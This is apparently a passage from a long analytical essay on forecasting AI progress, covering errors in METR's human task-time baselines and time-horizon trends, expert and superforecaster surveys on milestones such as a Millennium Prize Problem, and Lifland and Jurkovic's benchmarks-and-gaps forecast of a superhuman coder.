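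A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR says on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with its latest results, that agents usually finish several times faster than people. The agent has an even chance of success at that length overall, but its chances on individual tasks can be very different. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Much of what makes a task hard for an agent is therefore unrelated to its length.

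The last step is to compare each model's horizon with its release date. The logarithm of the horizon rose in nearly a straight line from 2019 to 2025, so the horizon doubled at roughly regular intervals. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

### Estimated and measured lengths

Kwa and colleagues had human baselines for 148 of 169 tasks, and researchers estimated the length of the other 21 (12%). Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR had to use an expert's estimate for 29% of the 228 tasks in a later version of the task set. The other tasks typically had about four human attempts each, including failures.

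In a March 2026 note, METR compared its estimates for some tasks with baselines it collected afterwards. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured length, which corresponds to a σ of 1.05. Developers' estimates in Jones's collections had a σ of about 0.69, which would put 80% of them within a factor of 2.4.

METR's estimators may have done worse because they were predicting how long strangers would take, while most of the developers were predicting their own work. Some of the apparent error in the estimates may also come from the measured task lengths, because METR found that a single baseline is within about a factor of three of a task's true length 80% of the time. These figures describe the scatter of the estimates and baselines. The note doesn't report the bias of the estimates, and METR assumed there was none when it modelled the effect of the noise.

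Kwa and colleagues also checked other people's time estimates for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test in which agents fix problems in open-source software. Annotators had sorted its tasks into ranges of expected time. METR's baseliners took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four tasks from the "less than 15 minutes" range. Two tasks from the one-to-four-hour range each took them between two and three hours.

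Seven timed attempts at six tasks are too few to establish a general bias, but there is a plausible reason why only the short estimates were wrong. The annotators had imagined an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, whereas the baseliners had to learn it during the timed attempts.

### Failed attempts

METR collected 558 baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, of which only 286 were successful. Leaving out the failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, as it did with Raff's reimplementations.

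In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a critic who had written one of the HCAST tasks gives an example of how a time limit can hide the difference between two tasks. Suppose one takes people 1 to 10 hours and the other 1 to 100 hours, with every time in its range equally likely. Baseliners mostly had to stop after 8 hours, so the successful times for both tasks would fall between 1 and 8 hours, and METR would rate both at about 4 hours. With no time limit, the geometric means would be 4.7 hours and 38 hours.

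Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and think it is largest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. They left out failed attempts because many failed for reasons that had little to do with how long the task takes. Some baseliners lacked the right expertise, and others gave up for no clear reason. The pay scheme also encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more.

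The size of the effect depends on how one treats failed attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for these failures raised the agents' horizons by 28–47%.

Failures matter even more when comparing agents with people. Fitting the same curve to the baseliners gives them a 50% time horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours on each task. Kwa and colleagues think the pay scheme makes this figure artificially low.

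Some commentators would still use the baseliners' curve as the standard, defining an agent's horizon as the task length beyond which people become more reliable than the agent. They argue that a fixed success rate of 50% is arbitrary, since people also fail at many long tasks. But METR's baselines are too weak a measure of human reliability for this purpose. The human and agent curves are nearly parallel, so a small change in either can move the point where they cross a long way. One analyst who tried this definition got a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years, for Claude Opus 4.5. Assuming that better-motivated people would succeed about twice as often on the longest tasks reduced it to 36 minutes. The baselines may still be a reasonable measure of how fast people work when they succeed.

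### Contractors and maintainers

The time a task takes also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues took several real issues from METR's own code and compared the code's maintainers with contractors who had never seen it. They got times from both groups for four of the issues.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min |
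| Correct a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 min |
| One half of a two-part issue | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min |

Kwa and colleagues summarise this as contractors taking 5–18 times as long. The contractor's solution to the second issue still needed changes before METR could use it, so the gap on that issue would have been wider if the contractor had finished.

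The differences between contractor and maintainer times vary much less than the ratios. This suggests that contractors spent an hour or more learning their way around the code and then worked at a fairly normal speed. If so, the ratio should be much smaller for long tasks. Four issues are too few to confirm this, and none took a maintainer more than 20 minutes. A task that takes weeks might also require far more knowledge of the project.

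The AI agents' results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times. Adding the comments took a maintainer about five minutes, but none of the three models METR tested succeeded in about 30 attempts. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours. It designed the tasks in its main suite to need little background knowledge, so the gap between contractors and experts is probably smaller there than on these issues. But a company that wants to know when agents could do its engineers' work would need task lengths based on how long engineers who know its code take.

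### A task author's objections

The HCAST contributor trusts METR's estimates even less than its baselines. No baseliner completed the contributor's task, so METR based its estimate mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. The contributor and the tester both earned more if the tester reported a longer time. The contributor is confident that they were honest but worries that others had the same incentive. METR's data also listed 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 hours for the hard version.

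However, the contributor repeated METR's analysis without the estimated tasks, and the trend hardly changed. One likely reason is that agents at the time failed almost all of those tasks. If an agent with a one-hour horizon fails a task, the curve barely changes whether METR rated that task at 10 hours or 18. The contributor warned that errors in the estimates could start to matter once agents got better.

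The contributor also repeated the analysis with only the tasks METR had kept private, in case agents had seen the others in training. The first attempt delayed the predicted date of a one-month horizon to 2039. METR staff replied that this attempt used only 32 of the 170 tasks and excluded all tasks under a minute, so it covered two years of models instead of six and had error bars about seven times as wide. After the contributor restored the short tasks, the delay was about half a year, or two years for a trend based only on models since GPT-4o.

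In the same exchange, METR staff wrote that they had spent over $150,000 on baselines and wished they had baselines for every task. They were most confident that horizons on their tasks were growing exponentially, less confident in the doubling time, and even less confident in the horizon of any particular model. They had the least confidence that the results would carry over to real software work.

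### The shortage of long tasks

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026), which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had human baselines for only five of these longer tasks. It doesn't identify them, but the new suite contains five RE-Bench tasks, which METR rates at eight hours by design. If they are the same five, METR had no measured completion time for any task in this range.

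Changing the tasks also changed the trend. The time horizon's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days with the old tasks to 131 days with the new ones (confidence interval 107 to 161 days). For models since 2024, it was 89 days. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the tasks it added come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

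By February 2026, agents could do so many of the tasks that METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated". This affected the confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 3.6 min | 1.6–7.5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 h | 0.5–1.8 h |
| o3 | 2.0 h | 1.2–3.4 h |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 h | 2.0–8.0 h |
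| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 h | 2.8–12 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3–66 h |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, partly because the human times for so many of the long tasks are guesses. The other rows date from January. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to about a fifth.

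METR's March note shows that the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is sensitive to changes in the data. The model occasionally failed at very easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell to 9 hours, although an agent with those results would be strictly better. The failures at easy tasks had made the fitted curve flatter, and there were too few long tasks to constrain the curve at that end. Leaving out tasks that METR had published reduced the horizon to 7.2 hours, mostly because this removed RE-Bench, on which Opus 4.6 did very well.

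Errors in the task lengths probably inflate the horizon too. The tasks with the longest ratings include many that METR rated too long by chance, as with the longest estimates at SiP. METR's best guess was that correcting for this would reduce the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its next major update came on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported new evaluations of public models. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

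METR addressed the shortage by adding tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite. It probably relied on estimates because long tasks take so much work to baseline. If half of all attempts succeed, four successful baselines for a 40-hour task could take eight weeks of skilled work. METR did check its earlier estimates, but that check is little help in judging the new ones, because baseliners seldom worked for more than eight hours.

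The update also included more open-ended work. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). A horizon of a working week therefore applies to tasks with a clear test of success. Many research blockers have no such test until someone has worked out what the problem is.

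Time horizons might be hard to extrapolate even if human task times were measured perfectly. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks lasting from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising with length in the same way on longer tasks.

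### How a constant error moves a date

If the horizon h doubles every D months, the time until it reaches a target length is

months = D × log₂(target / h)

An agent with a 12-hour time horizon that doubles every 4.3 months would need 3.8 doublings, or about 16 months, to reach 167 hours, which is one month of full-time work. If every task really takes people half as long as METR thinks, the agent's true horizon is 6 hours, so it would need one more doubling and would reach 167 hours 4.3 months later.

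An error by a factor of k moves the date by D × log₂(k), where D is the doubling time. The table applies this formula to the errors described above, using the doubling time since 2023 and the original one of 207 days (6.8 months).

| Possible correction | Factor | Date moves | With D = 4.3 months | With D = 6.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking failed attempts into account (largest effect) | 1.47 | earlier | 2.4 months | 3.8 months |
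| All lengths are twice too long | 2 | later | 4.3 months | 6.8 months |
| Systematic error as large as the spread between people | 2.3 | either way | 5.2 months | 8.2 months |
| Using maintainers' times (smallest gap) | 5 | later | 10 months | 16 months |
| Using maintainers' times (largest gap) | 18 | later | 18 months | 28 months |

The factor of 2.3 comes from ErnestScribbler. The last two rows are based on the assumption that the gap between contractors and maintainers is the same for tasks of every length. The four issues make this assumption doubtful.

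Horizons grow exponentially, so if all of METR's task lengths are wrong by a factor of two, the forecast shifts by only one doubling time. By contrast, a software project that needs twice as many hours as the team estimated takes twice as long.

Error in METR's human task times cancels out if a forecaster predicts when agents will complete tasks that METR rates at 167 hours, because the horizon and the target contain the same error. It does affect the forecast if the target is something outside METR's tasks, such as a month of work by a company's own researchers.

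### Why an error that changes with length is worse

Suppose METR's task lengths are correct for one-hour tasks but twice the true length for 10-hour tasks, four times for 100-hour tasks and eight times for 1,000-hour tasks. An agent has a horizon of one hour today, and the horizon METR measures doubles every 4.3 months.

| True length of task | METR's length | Expected date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
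| 10 hours | 20 hours | 14 months from now | 19 months from now |
| 100 hours | 400 hours | 29 months from now | 37 months from now |
| 1,000 hours | 8,000 hours | 43 months from now | 56 months from now |

Here the delay grows by 4.3 months with each tenfold increase in task length, because the error changes the slope of the trend. The true horizon doubles every 5.6 months instead of every 4.3. A constant error would delay all three dates equally. Nobody could detect the slope error by checking short tasks, since METR's lengths for those are correct.

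Kwa and colleagues illustrate the same point with OpenAI's o1 model, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. With a doubling time of 218 days, a one-month horizon would come about 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving o1's horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years, while making the doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

SWE-bench Verified may be a real example of such an error. Using the annotators' times, Kwa and colleagues calculated that the horizon rose 62-fold, from 0.8 minutes for Claude 3 Opus to 51 minutes for o1. On METR's own tasks it rose sixfold, from 6.4 to 39 minutes. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues think the annotators' times may have caused part of this difference, because those times were much too short for the easiest tasks and about right for longer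 ones.

It isn't clear which way METR's own task lengths are biased. Counting only successful attempts makes long tasks look too short, so true horizons may be growing faster than METR reports. Rewarding testers for reporting more hours would make long tasks look too long, so true horizons may be growing more slowly. The HCAST contributor suspects that METR's data contain both errors. Most of the easier tasks have baselines and many of the hardest have estimates, so the two errors together would make progress look too fast.

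Measuring tasks in maintainers' time could instead make the slope steeper. Suppose learning the code takes a contractor 80 minutes, whatever the task. A horizon of 90 minutes in contractors' time is then only 10 minutes in maintainers' time, while a horizon of 12 hours is still 10 hours 40 minutes. From the first horizon to the second, contractors' time grows eightfold and maintainers' time grows 64-fold.

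ErnestScribbler's reanalysis suggests that the errors detectable in METR's data have little effect on the doubling time. It changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which would move the date of a one-month horizon by less than two months in the 12-hour example. Replacing some of the tasks made a bigger difference. When METR did this in January 2026, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which brings the same date forward by about four months. METR also considers the choice of tasks its largest source of uncertainty.

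ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger baseliners had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, METR would have underestimated the length of hard tasks relative to easy ones, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one. A reanalysis also can't detect an error that appears only in tasks longer than anyone has timed. METR had baselines for only five of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, so it had almost no measurements beyond eight hours, and horizons are now several times longer than that.

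## Forecasts of when AI would reach technical milestones

Extrapolating METR's time horizons is one way to predict when AI will reach a milestone. Another is to ask people who follow the field. Most of them are predicting other people's work, unlike an engineer estimating her own project. Their forecasts used to be too early, but many recent ones have been too late.

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997, 39 years after the prediction (an overrun ratio of 3.9). Disappointed hopes like these led to "AI winters", when funding and interest fell sharply. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), overpromising gave AI researchers a bad reputation, so academics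 became much more cautious about predictions. Forecasts for self-driving cars were also missed. In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but none did.

### A famous open problem, expected around 2054

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers about future milestones since 2016. The 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents who had published at leading AI venues (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). Their median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

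The question was stricter than that summary suggests. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 version, in which an AI system would receive a list of long-standing problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems (seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize), and have to "solve one without more input from humans". A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

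About 250 people answered each question of this kind. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and the researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. For the mathematics problem, the average curve reached 50% after 27 years, in about 2050. That was the latest date among the survey's 39 tasks.

In September 2026, mathematicians at OpenAI used AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up" (Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026)). About 10,000 AI agents working in parallel solved the problem in 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars (The News International's *AI rumors spark frenzy over two Millennium Prize Problems* (2026)). In November, AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann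 hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem (VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026)).

The definition of "feasible" makes the error slightly larger. OpenAI solved the problem in September 2026, so by that definition the task was feasible about a year earlier, only roughly nine months after the 2024 survey.

The best defence of the forecast rests on the phrase "without more input from humans". VentureBeat notes that human researchers still supply the initial strategies. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) describes a dispute over how much of the Navier–Stokes result should count as AI's discovery, given the earlier human research. A strict judge might therefore say that the milestone has not been reached. But the forecast would be right only if AI kept needing this help until the 2050s, which seems very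 unlikely.

Survey dates also depend heavily on how researchers ask for them and combine them. Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. For machines that outperform people at every task, the first format gave a 50% chance within 17 years and the second within 34. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reports that taking the median of the respondents' curves instead of the mean can change the result a lot. The apparent move from 2050 to 2054 may therefore not reflect any change of opinion.

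Neither effect is large enough to explain the gap between 27 years and two or three. The make-up of the sample doesn't explain the error either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI, but that would make the forecast dates too early, and these were too late.

Mathematicians were surprised as well. After OpenAI announced solutions to more than 100 other problems in October, Proofs and Prompts collected mathematicians' responses in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the results "was complete science fiction".

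### Forecasts from the LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It compares AI experts with members of the public and with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The median was 20% for 2030 and 10% for 2027. This condition is easier to meet than AI Impacts', because helping a human mathematician is enough, and the experts expected it to be met sooner. Their forecasts weren't necessarily wrong, since one in ten events with a 10% chance should happen. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

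Forecasts of test scores are easier to check. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days. Todd, a writer on AI who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, predicted that the best AI system would solve 32% of them by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030. Most of the panel expected slower progress. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

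In April 2026 the institute asked about METR's 80% time horizon, the task length at which an AI agent succeeds four times in five. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these medians:

| Group | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Year in which it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
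| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two forecasts.

The forecasts fit an older, slower trend. The survey started 255 days before the end of the year. In that time, the horizon would grow from 1.5 to 3.5 hours if it doubled every 207 days, as METR first measured, and to 5.8 hours if it doubled every 131 days, as METR reported in January. The superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours. Both doubling times are for the 50% horizon, so this comparison assumes that the 80% horizon grows at the same rate.

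The experts' forecast for eight hours implies a further slowdown. Growth from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 is only 1.2 doublings in at least three years. The doubling time would have to become about four times as long as their forecast for 2026 implies.

### Cotra's January forecast

People who work on these measurements have also underestimated progress. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance of it falling between 15 and 40. At the time of the forecast, the best model had a horizon of about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 would have given somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra forecast a higher figure in case the faster recent pace was real.

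A few weeks later, METR reported a noisy 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. The model solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite rated at more than eight hours at least some of the time. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra withdrew the forecast. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

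Part of the argument was that very long tasks may not be much harder than long ones. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, but a month-long project usually consists of parts that different people can do at the same time. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and coordinate with each other, they might be able to keep making progress on a project of any length. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

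According to Faisal, METR's November results show the best models finishing tasks about a working week long. If that means a horizon of about 40 hours, it is at the top of Cotra's original range but well short of 100 hours. Cotra may therefore have overcorrected, though the comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then.

### How different groups did

In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. He thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. But leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Things they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

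That is an overrun ratio between 1 and 3, which looks much more like the record of software projects. Company leaders are partly predicting their own companies' work, so the planning fallacy may apply to them, and they also have an incentive to impress investors.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (difficult programming problems) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above the panel's average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
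| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Leading AI companies' annualised revenue | $225 billion by the end of 2026 (Todd) | Probably lower |
| GDP and employment | No large effects by now (most forecasters) | No large effects |

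The LEAP data only partly support Todd's ranking of the groups. In the 2026 survey, superforecasters expected the 80% time horizon to grow faster than experts did, and to reach eight hours two years earlier. Forecasting Research Institute also found that superforecasters had raised their rating of AI's likely impact over the previous nine months by about twice as much as experts had, though from a lower starting point. Superforecasters may have been too slow in 2025 and then corrected faster. Todd also writes that AI had reached the panel's three-hour forecast by April. However, METR published that result in May, and it was just below the median forecasts of both experts and superforecasters.

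In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. For the same reason, correctly predicting that AI would have little effect on GDP isn't strong evidence of skill. The small effect does show that AI can reach technical milestones earlier than forecast without its economic effects also arriving early.

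Some forecasts of technical progress were accurate. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey in which 421 people predicted AI's test scores at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7% (Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*). The forecasters were also close on most other tests related to AI research, but underestimated the score on Cybench, a hacking test, by 20 percentage points.

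Some of these forecasters had an advantage because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that o3's reported FrontierMath score of 24% was already above earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts. Many respondents also expected human-level AI by 2040, earlier than most AI researchers do.

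### Why a field can be early when its projects are late

A forecaster can mistake a lasting change in a trend for a temporary one. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last. Many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was reasonable at the time, but the faster pace continued, so those forecasts were too slow.

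Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well several possible trends predicted later results on four measures. On three of them, progress clearly accelerated, and reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. These three mainly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and companies can easily train models to do better. The fourth, based on unusual machine learning problems, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

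Percentage scores can also make steady progress look slow. Suppose the odds that AI solves a typical problem on a test double at regular intervals. A score of 2% then takes five doublings to reach 40%, but only four more to pass 90%. Someone who extends the early scores in a straight line will underestimate later ones. Todd made a similar mistake by treating a jump from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%, when it was closer to one from 10% to 20%.

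Growing resources can bring a milestone forward too. A single project usually has a roughly fixed team, while AI laboratories have been adding staff and computers. If a field's effort doubles every year, then after t years it will have done

(2^t − 1) / ln 2

years' worth of work at today's level of effort. A problem that needs 29 years of work at today's level, which would have taken until about 2054, would then take only 4.4 years. The real gain is smaller because twice the effort rarely produces twice the progress. Grace and colleagues found that most researchers had seen progress speed up during their own time in their area, so they knew about acceleration, but may not have allowed enough for more of it.

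A field also needs only one of its teams to succeed, and the gain from having many teams can be calculated. If F(t) is the chance that one team finishes by time t, the chance that none of n independent teams has finished is (1 − F(t))^n. The median time for the first team is the point at which this equals one half, so

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−1/n)

For twenty teams, F(t) is 0.034. In other words, the field has an even chance of having cleared the blocker when any one team has only a 3.4% chance. On a bell curve, that point is 1.82 standard deviations below the middle. If each team's time is lognormal with a median of m and a σ of 1,

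t = m × e^(−1.82) ≈ 0.16m

If a blocker would take a typical team a year, the first of the twenty teams would then clear it in about two months. The more the times vary, the sooner the first team finishes. With a σ of 0.5 it would need about five months, and with the σ of 1.7 implied by Raff's successful reimplementations it would need just over two weeks.

Real teams gain less because they aren't independent. They read the same papers and use similar methods, so one missing idea can delay them all. If half the variance in the logarithm of the time comes from causes that affect every team equally, the first of twenty finishes at about 0.27m. Some teams also start late or have too few computers, and no team can finish in less time than the shortest possible training run takes. OpenAI's 10,000 agents made many attempts at a single problem, but they probably shared many weaknesses, so they counted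 for far fewer than 10,000 independent teams.

OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about 21 months after the 2024 survey. Twenty independent teams would reduce the 29 years to 4.7, and doubling effort every year would reduce them to 4.4, but both are still too long. The two effects together would reduce the time to about two years. However, the number of teams and the rate of growth are invented, and AI Impacts had asked about the best-resourced laboratories, so respondents may already have allowed for some of this. The calculation shows only that neglecting these effects could produce an error as large as the survey's.

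These effects help much less when a milestone requires many things to work at once. Proving a theorem takes only one successful attempt, however many fail, but a self-driving car has to handle almost everything it meets on the road. Its developers therefore have to clear many blockers, and the slowest can delay the whole project. This may partly explain why forecasts for self-driving cars were too early and those for mathematics too late.

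### Did people choose the milestones afterwards?

AI might seem ahead of forecasts only because commentators pick the milestones it has passed. Todd chose the mathematics question from a long list after AI had solved such a problem. Other questions can make progress look much less impressive. For example, the forecast dates for 11 of 32 tasks moved later between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

Choosing different forecasts can even reverse the direction of the error. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five, and four had been too early, including Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The exception was a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.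 Five is a very small sample, and bold predictions attract the most attention.

Distant dates create another bias. If a milestone forecast for 2050 arrives in 2026, the forecast is already known to be too late, but no one can know that a forecast of 2050 was too early until that year. Even if forecasts were right on average, most of the errors visible today would be forecasts that were too late, because the milestones that will arrive later than expected are still censored cases.

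Forecasts of a score on a fixed date largely avoid this problem, and many were also too low. The LEAP panel underestimated AI on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, and the AI Digest respondents underestimated it on Cybench. For three of the five formal forecasts that Todd scored himself, the outcome fell within his stated range, and AI progressed faster than he expected in the other two. But these errors were much smaller than the error in the forecast about the open mathematics problem, and the AI Digest respondents were nearly right on most tests. Most of these tests also involve mathematics or programming, where AI has improved fastest.

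However, AI Impacts and LEAP both asked about the mathematics milestone before AI reached it, and sceptics had named it long before that. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI began solving Millennium Prize Problems (Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*).

Even so, this example probably overstates how inaccurate AI forecasts usually are. The task had the latest forecast date of the 39 in the 2023 survey, and the longest forecasts are the most likely to be too long by chance, as SiP's longest estimates were.

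## Adding up the gaps to automated AI research

A forecaster can predict when a distant milestone will be reached by listing the blockers in the way, estimating the time needed to clear each one and adding up the times. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used this method in *Timelines Forecast* to predict the automation of coding at AI companies. Their forecast supported AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent later that year.

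The forecast's milestone is a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. With 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 copies for every human research engineer, each working 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The system has to write the code for experiments but doesn't have to choose which ones to run.

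### Seven gaps after a benchmark

Lifland and Jurkovic call the method "benchmarks and gaps". They first estimated when AI would saturate RE-Bench, METR's collection of machine learning research problems. Saturation meant an average score of 1.5, roughly what the best human could get in eight hours. The best AI at the time scored about 0.6. They then listed seven gaps between an AI that saturates RE-Bench and a superhuman coder. Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so AI has to cross the gaps in order.

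Two professional forecasters from a company called FutureSearch also estimated the gaps. The table gives medians in months, with 80% ranges in brackets. All the estimates assume that AI keeps progressing at its 2024 pace.

| Gap | What AI must learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long coding tasks with clear instructions and tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
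| Engineering complexity | Work in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–34) |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Parallel projects | Handle several connected projects | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialisation | Do an AI company's actual projects | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
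| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many workers, 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Other | Anything the list leaves out | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–59) |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Lifland and Jurkovic had reasonable data for time horizons and for the falling cost of AI, but relied much more on judgement for the other gaps. For feedback loops, Lifland guessed that AI would take 1 to 18 months to stop needing repeated scored attempts at RE-Bench. That would be 5–50% of the way to handling tasks that are very hard to check, so Lifland multiplied by 2 to 10. Crossing the earlier gaps would already have covered 50–90% of the distance, so Lifland also multiplied by 10–50%. If these three ranges are independent, they give a median of about 4 months and an 80% range of 0.7 to 27 months. Lifland settled on 6 months, with a range of 0.8 to 45.

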